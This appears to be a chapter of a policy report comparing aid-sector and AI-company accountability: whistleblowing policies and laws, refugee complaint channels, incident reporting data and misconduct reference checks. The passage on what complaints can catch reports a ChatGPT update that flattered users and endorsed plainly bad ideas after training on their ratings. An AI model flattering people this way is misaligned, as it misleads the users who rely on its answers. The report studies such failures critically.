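Others who reported wrongdoing in this period suffered more directly. In November 2002 an employment tribunal found that the contractor DynCorp had treated a whistleblower in a Bosnian trafficking scandal in a "callous, spiteful and vindictive" way. The Swiss children's charity Terre des Hommes sued people for defamation in Ethiopia after they circulated information about paedophiles in its programme there.

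### The audit that MPs were promised

In March 2018, a month after the Haiti story, aid organisations met British ministers at a safeguarding summit. The measures the government announced afterwards included a promise "to plan for a systematic audit of whistleblowing practices across the sector". That July, in *Sexual exploitation and abuse in the aid sector*, the International Development Committee welcomed the audit and asked that it examine how well whistleblowing systems worked as well as what the policies said. The MPs were troubled that aid workers did not trust their employers to handle allegations of harassment and abuse, and that some people had suffered for making complaints.

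The International Development Committee's *Aid sector still slow to address legacy of sexual abuse and exploitation* reported that by October 2019 the audit had "yet to materialise" and progress on protecting whistleblowers had "seemingly stalled". DFID replied that the summit had stressed support for whistleblowers "without agreeing to a systematic audit". In 2021 the committee reported that there had been no full audit.

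The promise's loose wording made DFID's denial easier. Organisations had agreed only to plan for an audit, and the announcement named neither an organiser nor a date. The 1994 Code of Conduct had the same weakness.

DFID pointed MPs to assessments of 31 of its partner organisations by the charity Keeping Children Safe, which found that the organisations rarely told whistleblowers where to get outside support and advice. The MPs also wanted to know what happened to people who had used the whistleblowing systems, and their own survey gave some indication. Most respondents believed their organisation had adequate policies and practices to protect whistleblowers, but of those who said they had tested them, 57% found them inadequate.

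That figure may be too high for the sector as a whole, because people with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey. It still shows why an auditor should question staff who have used a reporting channel separately from those who have only read about it.

### Disclosures to the Charity Commission

Whistleblowers made 546 disclosures to the Charity Commission in the year to March 2025 (Charity Commission, 2025), up from 87 in 2015–16, when Evans first approached it. Disclosures mainly about safeguarding rose from 24 in 2017–18 to 89 the following year, after the Oxfam story broke. They peaked at 122 in 2020–21 and fell to 84 by 2024–25.

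Wrongdoing in charities is unlikely to have increased sixfold in nine years, so much of the rise probably comes from a greater willingness to report. The Commission has also made reporting easier by setting up a dedicated email address, offering a follow-up call to people who use it, and having the charity Protect run a confidential advice line on its behalf. But we cannot tell from the figures how much of the rise is due to more wrongdoing and how much to more reporting.

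The 546 disclosures reveal little about aid agencies, because only 23 concerned charities classified under overseas aid or famine relief. The low number could mean that aid agencies have few problems, that they handle reports well themselves, or that staff abroad do not know about the Commission or see no point in contacting it. The Commission treats volunteers and trustees who report serious concerns as whistleblowers, but those who do not count as workers have no statutory protection.

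The Commission opened 363 cases in response to the disclosures and had closed 312 of them by the end of the year. In 210 of these, about two-thirds, it decided that further action would be disproportionate. It gave advice or an action plan in 84 and used its powers to gather information in eight. It does not report how many of the whistleblowers kept their jobs, which is probably what staff deciding whether to report would most want to know.

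### OpenAI's exit agreements

Organisations can also use contracts to silence people. Miranda Brown, a consultant, told the International Development Committee that aid organisations had pushed workers out and forced them to sign non-disclosure agreements. The MPs could not establish how common this was, so they recommended that the government make the organisations it funds report how many such agreements they sign.

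OpenAI attached much more money to a similar promise. It required departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company in order to keep their vested equity, the stake they had already earned. The Information, a technology news site, reported that whistleblowers asked the US financial regulator to investigate. OpenAI withdrew the terms in May 2024, after the press revealed them.

OpenAI (2026) says it had introduced a 24-hour line for anonymous reports a month earlier. For a few weeks, employees could report a danger anonymously inside the company but risked losing a large part of their savings if they refused to promise silence when they left. An outsider who checked only whether a hotline existed would have formed too favourable a view of how well the company protected its staff.

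In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, there were thirteen signatories, who complained that confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation kept them from raising legitimate concerns. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms, to create an anonymous route to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to protect staff who go public after other routes have failed. The signatories who still worked at OpenAI did not give their names.

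### Which AI companies have published a policy

OpenAI published its internal whistleblowing policy in October 2024, the first frontier AI company to do so, according to AIWI, a Berlin-based group that supports AI whistleblowers. Anthropic followed with a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework. OpenAI published a revised policy in January 2026. AIWI listed xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as not having published theirs.

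An unpublished policy can still be a good one. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), which predates OpenAI's revision, gave Google an average of 4.9 out of 10, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. Anthropic and Google received full marks for the range of people they protected, and OpenAI received 3. Anthropic's policy was still private at that point, according to the company's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Publishing a policy lets outsiders find faults such as OpenAI's narrow coverage, but the company still has to fix them.

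A score is less useful for judging who receives the reports. At OpenAI, reports of possible violations go to the compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams, and certain issues may reach the board's audit committee. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed to a conflict of interest, because the legal team would also have to defend the company.

None of the six companies covered in AIWI's *AI Companies* publishes the outcomes of its staff's reports. Oxfam, by contrast, has published figures on sexual abuse allegations since 2007. When AIWI campaigned for AI companies to publish their policies, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, The Information reported.

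There seems to be no published survey of AI company staff comparable to the MPs' survey of aid workers, so outsiders have little evidence on whether employees know about or trust their company's reporting channels.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53 gives some AI staff legal protection that does not depend on their employer's promises. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, explains that the law applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. The largest developers by revenue have extra duties.

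SB 53's whistleblower section covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, and their company may not punish them for it or use a contract to stop them. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and inform officers and directors every quarter.

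These protections would have helped Evans, whose job was managing risk, but a similar rule would probably not have covered the senior employee who reported the abuse in Haiti. An engineer outside the safety team at an AI company could be in the same position. Older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, but the engineer may have seen something dangerous but legal. SB 53 also doesn't cover contractors, who often test models.

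The European Union protects a wider group. Its whistleblower directive covers former staff, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and people who help someone report, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. In November 2025 the European AI Office, which oversees the most capable models, opened an online channel where people can report anonymously. Anyone who works with a model's developer can use it, but national courts in Europe enforce the ban on retaliation, so the ban is much more useful to employees in Europe than to those in the United States.

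In May 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act with support from both parties. It would cover employees and contractors nationwide, including those who report that a company has failed to address a serious danger, even if that danger is not illegal. Congress had not passed the bill by early 2026, and by September Congress was deadlocked over AI legislation in general. According to The Information, several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied against whistleblower protection bills on the grounds that trade secrets could leak.

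### Why reporting is harder in AI, and why it is easier

An aid worker who sees a colleague trading food for sex knows that it is wrong and has usually signed a code that forbids it. By contrast, an AI researcher may see a test result suggesting that a model could help someone build a weapon, while colleagues argue that the test was badly designed. Releasing the model may also be legal. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, so the researcher could be right about the danger and still have no protection.

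Trade secrets also complicate reporting, because the evidence may describe how the model works. OpenAI's policy forbids revealing trade secrets except in disclosures the law protects. This rule is reasonable for a company whose technology foreign governments might want to steal, but an employee has to work out, perhaps without a lawyer, whether the law protects disclosing a particular document.

AI staff have better job prospects elsewhere than most aid workers. An experienced researcher who loses a job can usually find another quickly, whereas a local aid worker in a refugee camp may be supporting a whole family on the only salary available. Evans said that the greatest risk in the cases she investigated was that someone would attack the person who reported, which few AI researchers have to consider.

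Good job prospects do not protect a researcher's equity, however. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she earns $500,000 a year and has $3 million in vested equity. If she loses her job for reporting a danger and finds another in three months, she loses $125,000 in salary. If the company can also cancel her equity, she loses $3.125 million, 25 times as much. A company that wants staff to speak up therefore has to give up, in their contracts, the power to cancel vested equity.

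### Judging a company's whistleblowing policy

Someone assessing an AI company's policy could ask these seven questions, each drawn from a failure or gap in one of the two sectors.

| Question | Answer to look for | Failure or gap behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it? | All current and former staff, and contractors | SB 53 covers mainly safety staff |
| What can they report? | Serious dangers and breaches of the safety framework, even if legal | Oxfam's managers decided the country director had not breached its code |
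| Who receives the report? | A board member or outsider independent of managers and the legal team | Allegations in Haiti stopped at the country director |
| Who must answer, and when? | A named person, in writing, by a fixed date | Oxfam's leadership team did not discuss Evans's report |
| Can staff go straight to a regulator and keep their equity? | Yes, in the employment and exit contracts too | OpenAI's exit agreements |
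| What does the company publish? | Yearly numbers of reports, outcomes, and reporters who have since left | The Charity Commission does not report what happens to whistleblowers |
| Has an outsider tested it? | A confidential survey of staff who have used it | The audit that MPs were promised in 2018 |

OpenAI's public description of its policy is strong on access to regulators, since it says employees may report to government agencies, including California's attorney general. It is weaker on who receives reports, which go first to the company's own departments, and it sets no deadline for a reply. SB 53 partly makes up for the missing deadline by requiring monthly updates, but only for the employees it covers. OpenAI could extend those updates to all its staff and contractors at little cost, and publish yearly totals of reports without revealing trade secrets.

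## Taking complaints from the people affected

Staff who report wrongdoing usually know their organisation's rules and have some idea who to tell. A woman queuing for food in a refugee camp may know neither, and the man she would complain about may be handing out the food. In Haiti, senior employees rather than callers to Oxfam's complaints line prompted the investigation.

### How a complaint gets through

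A person with a complaint first has to know that the conduct breaks a rule and that someone accepts complaints about it. She then needs a way to complain that she can use, which depends on language, literacy, distance and whether she has a phone. She also has to decide that the likely result is worth the risk. Someone at the agency has to record what she said and pass it to an investigator who does not answer to the accused. Finally, the agency has to act and tell her what it did. Her neighbours will probably wait to see what happens to her before they complain themselves.

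Unlike a dissatisfied shopper, an aid recipient can rarely go elsewhere. In a hypothetical case, a family receives food worth $60 a month, and the mother thinks there is a 10% chance that they will lose a year of it if she complains. Her expected loss is $72. If she also thinks there is only a 5% chance that the agency will act, complaining makes sense only if she values that action at more than $1,440, or two years of food. This calculation leaves out violence and shame. The agency can make complaining more worthwhile by guaranteeing that a complaint never affects rations, or by acting on more of the complaints it gets.

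Many aid recipients don't complain because they don't know how. According to ALNAP's *Crisis-affected populations, accountability and dignity* (2022), only one in three said they could give feedback or complain, about the same as in 2018. In the Central African Republic, Ground Truth Solutions (2021), which surveys aid recipients, found that 26% knew how to complain, and that 36% of those who had complained got a response. If everyone who knew how had complained and agencies had responded at the same rate, about nine in every 100 recipients would have heard back. The *Grand Bargain 2019 summary* (2019) reports a higher figure, typically just over half of affected people knowing how to complain. The surveys covered different places, so the lower later figures don't show a decline.

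In the 2019 surveys, staff strongly believed that people who complained would get an answer, but people who had complained said they rarely got one. In 2025, practitioners also rated their targeting of the people in most urgent need more highly than recipients did, with 67% of practitioners and 51% of recipients calling it good or excellent, according to ALNAP figures in the Lowy Institute's *The aid system is doing less with less*. This difference in views may help explain why agencies that assess themselves overrate their complaint handling, which is the commitment auditors score lowest.

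### What refugees told HAP

HAP, a forerunner of the CHS Alliance, asked refugees whether they would report sexual exploitation or abuse by an aid worker. Between August and November 2007, a consultant and local assistants spoke with 295 people, individually or in small groups, in 65 discussions in Kenya, Namibia and Thailand. The vast majority said they would not complain (Lattu 2008, *To complain or not to complain*).

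Refugees had reasons not to complain besides a shortage of complaint boxes. They feared retaliation and the loss of aid, and did not trust the series of strangers who would handle a complaint to keep it secret. Many thought their neighbours would treat the person who complained as the troublemaker. Others worried that, without proof, people would accuse them of inventing a story to get resettled abroad. Camp leaders pressed refugees to settle such matters internally, and gained money or status from the problems they helped to resolve. Some refugees wanted prison for the abuser and compensation for the victim, neither of which an agency's internal investigation can deliver.

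The training programme behind the consultations had run workshops for more than 430 aid workers since 2005, and about a third of the people consulted in Kenya and Namibia knew that aid workers had standards of conduct. But only three of the 295 said an agency had ever asked for their ideas on preventing abuse. Training staff and publicising a code seem to have done little to persuade refugees that complaining was safe.

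The refugees noticed when agencies dismissed people. In Osire, the Namibian camp, some saw recent dismissals as a deterrent, though they suggested that abusers might become more careful and buy their victims' silence. Few of them knew that the agencies had investigated first, so many believed the accused had lost their jobs without a hearing. Agencies could have corrected this by announcing that they had investigated, without naming anyone.

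HAP asked people what they would do, which can differ from what they do when abuse happens. Lattu gives no exact count of those who would stay silent, and the participants were not a random sample. In Osire, aid agencies chose whom to invite, and the discussions took place across tables in a hospital annex, which may have made people guarded. HAP did not consult anyone displaced within their own country. The consultations are therefore better evidence of why refugees stay silent than of how many do.

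### Survivors' representatives and the hotlines of eastern Congo

A decade later, Britain's aid ministry, DFID, ran a similar exercise after the Haiti story broke. Between June and October 2018, 24 of its country offices consulted local partners, and its safeguarding unit approached 30 organisations and experts in Britain. Officials mostly spoke to people who represent survivors, to avoid making traumatised people relive the abuse. *Sexual Exploitation, Abuse and Harassment in the international aid sector* (2018) is therefore mainly second-hand testimony, and DFID acknowledged that some organisations were reluctant to judge particular agencies' systems.

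The representatives described much the same fears as the refugees in 2007, but put more emphasis on the futility of reporting. One asked, "why take the risk in reporting when you know you will just be ignored?" They also said people with disabilities often could not use the existing channels. They wanted survivors to be able to report face to face, in confidence, to a trusted person in the community, preferably a woman. The agreement with HAP is encouraging, but the two exercises are not fully independent, because DFID supported its point about retaliation with an earlier study whose findings, as DFID words them, closely match HAP's.

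The non-profit CLEAR Global tested complaint channels in North Kivu, in eastern Congo, for *Insights into community needs and wishes* (2022). Its researchers spent three weeks there and spoke to 106 people in two communities and 18 aid workers. The World Health Organization, whose own staff were at the centre of the Ebola abuse scandal there, partnered in the research and paid for it. The researchers also called the 11 hotlines that more than 23 organisations were using, and often had to ring several times during office hours before anyone answered.

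All 11 hotlines offered French and ten offered Swahili. Four also offered Lingala and Tshiluba, which many people in the east do not understand. None officially offered Kumu or Nande, local languages that many participants preferred to speak. A caller who could not understand the operator might have to reveal the abuse to a neighbour who could interpret. Some posters listed numbers that no longer worked, and another listed no number but read that aid "cannot be exchanged for sexual or other favours".

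Suggestion boxes could expose complainants to the people they accused. One survivor put a complaint in a box and watched the man she was accusing open it. He knew who had written it, and she left her job. In another case, an older male community leader said of any woman who reported abuse to an aid organisation, "We will beat her", and explained that otherwise everyone would lose aid. The four other leaders present applauded. The researchers warn that this attitude may be specific to that community, where insecurity already made aid deliveries infrequent.

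Many women did not see a relationship with an aid worker as something to report. They called such a man a *kisakoshe*, or money bag, and one said that without the relationship "the children won't have anything to eat". Agencies consider this exploitation, but a successful complaint would end the woman's income. A better hotline would not change that, which is why women in the study asked for financial support.

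CLEAR Global found few survivors willing to take part, and it spoke to no male, adolescent or child survivors. Those who took part had mostly gone first to a friend or relative and then to a Congolese woman who provided services locally. Women who reported to such a person said they received support and understanding. The small sample doesn't affect the findings about faults in the hotlines and posters, which the researchers could check directly.

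### The Harmonised Reporting Scheme

Until recently, each agency counted cases of sexual exploitation, abuse and harassment (SEAH) in its own way, if at all. The CHS Alliance's Harmonised Reporting Scheme gives agencies a common form for submitting anonymous records of these cases. A pilot began in October 2022 with 24 organisations. By June 2025, 92 were contributing, and the number of incidents recorded has since reached 1,000.

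The fullest analysis is CHS Alliance's *Trends in Sexual Exploitation, Abuse & Harassment (SEAH) in the Aid Sector* (2025). It covers 204 incidents from October 2024 to March 2025, of which 133 were against aid recipients and their communities and 71 against staff. Victims reported 19% of the 133 cases and aid workers reported 43%, including 11% reported by staff of a different organisation. Most of the rest were reported by relatives, neighbours and community volunteers. Protecting whistleblowers therefore also protects aid recipients, because agencies learn of so many of these cases from their staff.

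Victims were least likely to report the most serious harm themselves. They reported 31% of the harassment cases and 21% of the exploitation cases, but only 8% of the sexual abuse cases (actual or threatened assault). Children made up 40% of the victims, and reports about them usually went to a staff member someone already knew.

Hotlines received 17% of all reports but 47% of those from victims. This seems to conflict with what women said in North Kivu, but the pattern varies by country. Hotlines received two-thirds of reports in Bangladesh and a tenth in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where three-quarters went to the agency's own staff. Bangladesh supplied only about eight of the 133 cases, so a few more could change its figure substantially. Still, an agency that closed its hotline because few people used it might remove the channel that victims use most.

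Agencies substantiated 40 of the 133 cases (30%). They found 24 unsubstantiated and 18 inconclusive, did not investigate 14, and had 37 that were still open or had some other status, so the 30% figure does not mean that the other 70% of complaints were false. Where investigators reached a clear finding either way, they upheld the complaint in 40 of 64 cases (63%). CHS Alliance states that false reports are rare. That may be true, but these figures can't establish it, because an unsubstantiated complaint may be false or just hard to prove.

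The sources for the two later rounds are shorter summaries from CHS Alliance: *SEAH Harmonised Reporting Scheme (HRS)*, for April to September 2025, and *SEAH Harmonised Reporting Scheme (HRS) Snapshot* (2026). The numbers marked "about" in the table are the published percentages multiplied by the totals.

| | Oct 2024 – Mar 2025 | Apr – Sept 2025 | Oct 2025 – Mar 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 204 | 147 | 145 |
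| Against aid recipients and communities | 133 | about 91 | about 72 |
| Against staff | 71 | about 56 | about 72 |
| Recipients' cases reported by the victim | 19% | 25% | 15% |
| Recipients' cases substantiated | 30% | 31% | 35% |

The share of cases that victims reported themselves rose and then fell, but the latest figure, 15%, is only about 11 cases, so much of the change could be due to chance. In the same round, staff who were victims reported 32% of their own cases, about twice the rate among recipients. Staff have easier access to reporting systems, and they don't depend on the agency for food.

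In the first of these rounds, agencies dismissed the perpetrator in about half of the cases they substantiated. They dismissed none of the senior managers accused of abusing recipients, who either resigned or left when their contracts ended, but these were only about four people, or 3% of the accused in those cases. In the latest round, managers were 45% of those accused of abusing staff, and cases against senior managers led to dismissal least often and to no action most often. The numbers are small each time, but the pattern has recurred, and it matches the Charity Commission's finding that Oxfam appeared to treat senior staff in Haiti more leniently.

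One in five of the cases that ended without action did so because the reporting organisation had no authority over the accused. About 38% of those accused of harming recipients in the first round were volunteers, contractors, partner organisations' staff and others working on an agency's behalf.

### Why fewer complaints can be bad news

The total fell by 28% between the first two rounds, from 204 to 147 (148 in one passage of the summary), even though more organisations were taking part. The scheme's coordinator, Mathilde Belli, called the fall "a red flag" (quoted in Baldwin, 2026, *What 1,000 SEAH-reported incidents tell us about safeguarding risks*). She said that agencies were cutting the staff whom people trusted enough to tell, and that some reporting channels had disappeared. An agency could still present such a fall to a donor as progress.

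The number of recorded cases depends on how much abuse occurs and what share of it is recorded. If there are 1,000 cases of abuse and the scheme records 20% of them, the total is 200. If abuse rises to 1,100 cases but the scheme records only 13%, the total falls to 143. Someone who sees only the totals would conclude that aid had become much safer.

Safeguarding work did shrink around that time. A March and April 2025 survey by the Inter-Agency Standing Committee, which coordinates UN and other aid agencies, found that 29% of organisations had reduced or suspended their work against sexual exploitation. CHS Alliance found in 2026 that community engagement and safeguarding were among the first functions agencies cut.

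The split between recipients and staff also fits this explanation. Cuts to community hotlines and outreach would mainly reduce reports from recipients, because staff can still email headquarters. Cases of misconduct against recipients fell in both later rounds and ended about 46% lower, while cases against staff dipped and then returned to their starting level. If aid work had simply become safer, both should have ended lower.

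Other explanations are possible. Agencies with less money reach fewer people, which would reduce contact between aid workers and recipients. The first total included some reports with no known date, which may have inflated it. The membership also changed. In the pilot year, the 24 organisations reported 133 incidents, according to Devex's *New data reveals sexual abuse remains a cancer in the aid sector*, an average of nearly three each per half-year. By early 2025 the average was a little over two, perhaps because smaller national organisations had joined.

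An absence of reports is just as ambiguous. Sudan, Mali and Haiti are among the countries with the highest risk of sexual exploitation by aid workers. Scheme members work in all three but recorded no cases against aid recipients there in the round ending in March 2025. The Democratic Republic of the Congo accounted for 21% of such cases, partly because the scheme had worked closely with local networks there.

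The CHS Alliance could make its totals easier to interpret by also reporting results for only the organisations that took part in every round. Agencies could publish how many complaint channels were open and what share of recipients knew about them. If awareness and access held steady while complaints fell, a real decline in abuse would be more plausible.

### Who can complain about an AI system

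AI companies can hear from users much more easily than from the other people their systems affect. Users have an account and an app with a feedback button, while third parties have agreed to nothing and may not know that a model was involved. A third party might be a job applicant whom an employer's software rejected, or a pensioner who sent money to a caller with a cloned voice. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn ordinary photographs of real women and children into sexualised images, which harmed the people pictured whether or not they had an xAI account.

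AI users depend much less on their supplier than refugees do on aid agencies. Most can switch to a competitor, and a company is unlikely to punish them for complaining. Exceptions include a small firm whose product runs on one company's model and a lonely person attached to a particular chatbot. For most people, the harder steps are noticing the harm, tracing it to a model and finding out which company is responsible. Aid agencies also had trouble establishing responsibility when the accused worked for a partner or contractor. Similarly, an AI developer may reply that the complaint should go to the business that built an app on its model, and that business may blame the model.

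Four main kinds of channel exist in 2026.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback or report button in the product | Users | Bad answers that the user notices | Third parties may have no access to it |
| Flaw disclosure and bounties | Mostly skilled researchers | Security holes and ways around safeguards | The company decides which flaws count |
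| Regulators | Potentially anyone in the jurisdiction | Breaches of law and repeated harms | The person who complained may get no remedy |
| Courts | People with a serious injury and a lawyer | Harm traceable to a product | They act late and at high cost |

The White House commitments of 2023 included bounties, which pay outsiders who find and report flaws. A bounty's scope matters as much as the size of the reward. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in 2023, it excluded problems with the content of the model's answers, which are what most users would want to complain about. Anthropic has since paid researchers to find ways around its models' safeguards. Even a generous bounty does little for someone who has suffered harm but cannot describe it in technical terms.

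The law gives some third parties a complaint channel that companies have not offered voluntarily. Anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the EU's AI Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority, though the authority does not have to compensate them. California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as developers.

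The US Take It Down Act sets a short deadline, which most complaint channels lack. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The duty falls on the site hosting the image, so the company whose model produced it may never hear of the complaint unless the site passes it on.

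Courts can force a company to hand over internal records, but someone usually has to suffer serious harm first. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI announced parental controls within weeks. Lawsuits can get a company's attention, but few people who receive harmful answers will have the evidence, money or stamina to sue.

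### What companies publish about complaints

No leading AI company seems to publish how many people reported harm from its models, how many of those reports it investigated and what it did as a result. Anthropic reports how many accounts it has banned, how many users appealed and how many appeals succeeded, but these appeals are complaints about the company's decision to ban an account. OpenAI publishes the number of reports it makes to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation, which record what the company detected on its own service.

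AI companies could use the format of the aid sector's scheme. They would count reports by type of harm and by whether a user, a third party or an employee made them, then state how many they upheld, rejected, left open or never examined. They already handle far more data than this about their products. Companies would probably object that reporting honestly would make them look worse than their rivals, as it did Oxfam. A shared scheme that combines anonymous figures from several companies would reduce that disadvantage, although there are so few frontier developers that outsiders might guess which company each case came from.

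Such a commitment should avoid a target for fewer complaints, because a company could meet it by moving the report button deeper into its menus. Better targets would be the share of complaints that get a reasoned answer within, say, 30 days, and the share of people surveyed, including those who don't use the product, who know where to complain.

### What complaints can and cannot catch

Complaint channels work best for harms that are common, visible and easy to trace to a product. In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT made it so flattering that it endorsed plainly bad ideas. Users complained in public, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. But user feedback had also contributed to the problem. OpenAI later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which probably weakened its safeguards against flattery. Such ratings measure whether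 users liked an answer, which is a poor guide to whether it did harm.

Misuse is harder to catch because the user may be the only witness, and a user who got help planning a cyberattack has no reason to complain. The women in North Kivu who kept quiet about a *kisakoshe* were in a far more sympathetic position, but they too benefited from a breach that only they could report. The victims of the attack may eventually complain to the police, who may never learn that an AI model was involved.

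Reports of rare flaws can get lost among other complaints. Suppose a dangerous fault appears once in ten million conversations, and one in a thousand of the users who see it reports it. A company with a billion conversations a day would receive one such report every ten days, among thousands about wrong answers and billing. A well-run team might still spot it, particularly if it sorts reports by how severe the harm could be rather than by how many people report the same problem.

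A catastrophe that happens only once, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to design, may have no earlier victims to complain. The public also cannot complain about a model that a company is still using only internally, because nobody outside has encountered it. Complaints could at most reveal near misses, such as when a user reports that a model gave detailed help with something dangerous. A company that relies on such reports needs a channel that treats one credible warning as urgent even if no one has been hurt.

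## Reporting incidents and sharing information between organisations

An organisation can investigate a complaint and dismiss the person responsible, yet still leave people elsewhere at risk. The country director who left Oxfam in 2011 was running Action Against Hunger's programme in Bangladesh by 2012. When the Haiti story broke in 2018, Action Against Hunger said it had contacted Oxfam before hiring him and received no warning, and that former Oxfam colleagues had given him good references. Oxfam itself rehired one of the other men as a consultant in Ethiopia within months of dismissing him.

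Peer accountability, in which organisations share information with each other or examine each other's work, could have prevented both appointments. Aid agencies exchange references about sexual misconduct and have sent joint teams to review one another. AI companies have begun to do similar things, though they mostly share information about models and attacks.

### How the Misconduct Disclosure Scheme works

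The Steering Committee for Humanitarian Response (SCHR), an alliance of nine large aid organisations, launched the Misconduct Disclosure Scheme in January 2019. SCHR's executive secretary, Price-Jones (2019), wrote in *SCHR's Misconduct Disclosure Scheme* that agencies had traditionally been reluctant to disclose information about misconduct, which let abusers change employers with impunity. Police checks could not solve the problem, because most misconduct never reaches a police database, largely to protect survivors, and some of it is legal in the country where it happens.

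The scheme has no central list of offenders. It gives employers a standard form, the Statement of Conduct, and a procedure for using it, which the Misconduct Disclosure Scheme's *Frequently Asked Questions* and the Misconduct Disclosure Scheme's *DPIA*, a template for assessing data protection risks, set out:

1. The recruiter tells the candidate about the scheme and asks for consent to the checks.
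2. Shortly before making an offer, the recruiter sends the form to every employer the candidate has had in at least the past five years, whether or not they belong to the scheme.
3. Each past employer states whether it found that the candidate had committed sexual exploitation, abuse or harassment, and whether it is investigating such an allegation now. If it did find misconduct, it gives the type, the penalty and the date. It may also reply that it cannot answer, and explain why.
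4. The candidate can comment on the reply, and the recruiter has to consider those comments.
5. The recruiter decides whether to hire. A bad report does not automatically disqualify anyone.

Members must answer each other's requests, but other employers don't have to. Each January, members report how many people they recruited, how many requests they sent, how many answers they received and how many candidates they rejected as a result.

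In Europe, the scheme's legal basis for using personal data is "legitimate interests", which lets an organisation use the data if its reasons outweigh the person's interests. The scheme counts the safety of the communities that agencies serve among those reasons. Recruiters still ask for consent, but it is not entirely voluntary, because candidates who refuse will often no longer be considered for the job.

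If the scheme had existed in 2011, Oxfam's answers should have exposed the men it dismissed for sexual misconduct, but they might not have exposed the country director. The scheme can pass on only what the last employer was willing to find. Oxfam's senior managers had decided that he did not breach its code of conduct, so Oxfam could have truthfully replied that it had made no finding against him. Members have since agreed to finish investigations even when the accused resigns, but that would not have helped here, because Oxfam finished its investigation.

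### Why rejections became rarer

The Misconduct Disclosure Scheme had 15 members in February 2020, when the British government urged every UK aid agency to join. The aim was to have 200 charities in the scheme by the end of that year, according to May (2020), in *UK aid agencies urged to join sexual misconduct data sharing scheme*. Membership only passed 100 late in 2021, but by 2026 it was more than 380. By then, members had made over 220,000 checks and rejected 677 job applications.

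That is about 0.3% of checks, compared with 1.3% in 2019. Both percentages are calculated from the yearly totals to 2023 in the Misconduct Disclosure Scheme's *Implementation Data*.

| Year | Recruitments | Requests | Requests answered | Rejections | Rejections per request | Rejections per recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,381 | 2,681 | 69% | 36 | 1.34% | 1.51% |
| 2020 | 11,014 | 7,795 | 75% | 39 | 0.50% | 0.35% |
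| 2021 | 18,250 | 18,995 | 89% | 71 | 0.37% | 0.39% |
| 2022 | 29,273 | 57,065 | 90% | 88 | 0.15% | 0.30% |
| 2023 | 26,166 | 50,667 | 86% | 151 | 0.30% | 0.58% |

The share of requests that led to a rejection fell partly because members sent more requests per recruitment, about one in 2019 and about two in 2022 and 2023. If a recruiter writes to two former employers and one of them reports misconduct, that counts as two requests but only one rejection. The number of rejections per recruitment dropped sharply in 2020 but has not fallen steadily since, and it nearly doubled in 2023.

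The high rate in the first year could have several causes. The pilot had only 14 organisations, so one or two of them could have produced much of the total, and they may have started with their riskiest posts. Rejections also include candidates whose past employers did not provide the information, and in 2019 employers left 831 requests unanswered. CHS Alliance's *Accountability in Action* says the scheme stopped 677 "perpetrators". That word is too strong, since some of the 677 may have been rejected only because a former employer did not provide the information.

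The most encouraging explanation is that abusers who know they will be checked may not apply. But the figures would look the same if abusers were applying to organisations outside the scheme instead, which would put the people those organisations serve at risk. SCHR could learn more by counting candidates who withdraw when they hear about the checks, and by separating rejections for reported misconduct from rejections for missing answers.

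Some members also did not check every recruit. In 2020 members made 3,219 more recruitments than requests, so at least 29% of recruitments went ahead without a request. The original plan was to publish each member's figures, but the Misconduct Disclosure Scheme's *Advisory Panel Recommendations* (2020) advised publishing only combined totals for 2020, to spare partial implementers "unhelpful criticism". This may have kept hesitant organisations in the scheme, but it left donors unable to tell which members were using it properly. The same document did allow SCHR a modest sanction, which was to delist members that submit no data.

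The UN uses a different system, Clear Check, a central database of former UN personnel. *Global Report on Protection from Sexual Exploitation and Abuse and Sexual Harassment* (Reddick, 2021) found that UN bodies had run 91,051 searches by June 2021 and stopped one hire. In its first two years, the Misconduct Disclosure Scheme led to 75 rejections from 10,476 requests, or one in 140. Clear Check held only 327 names, all from within the UN, so a search could not reveal what a charity or private employer knew. People on the list may also have expected to be rejected and so not reapplied. Reddick thought the gap between the two systems needed explaining, and the comparison suggests that asking past employers finds more than searching a short list.

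### Fairness to the accused, and the people nobody checks

A reference can end a career even if the employer that supplies it investigated badly. The scheme's own risk assessment rates it as "possible" that someone will lose work because of a poor investigation, inaccurate records or conduct that posed no real danger, and "probable" that past employers will share more than they need to. The safeguards include giving candidates the right to comment, requiring past employers to explain how they define misconduct, and allowing those employers to leave out harassment findings that do not indicate a serious risk.

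These safeguards help most when the investigation was sound and the dispute is about how serious the conduct was. They help less when the investigators never interviewed the right witnesses, because the recruiter has only the finding and the candidate's denial. The question about current investigations is harder to defend, since a candidate can lose a job because of it before investigators reach a finding. But without it, staff could escape the scheme by resigning as soon as a complaint arrived.

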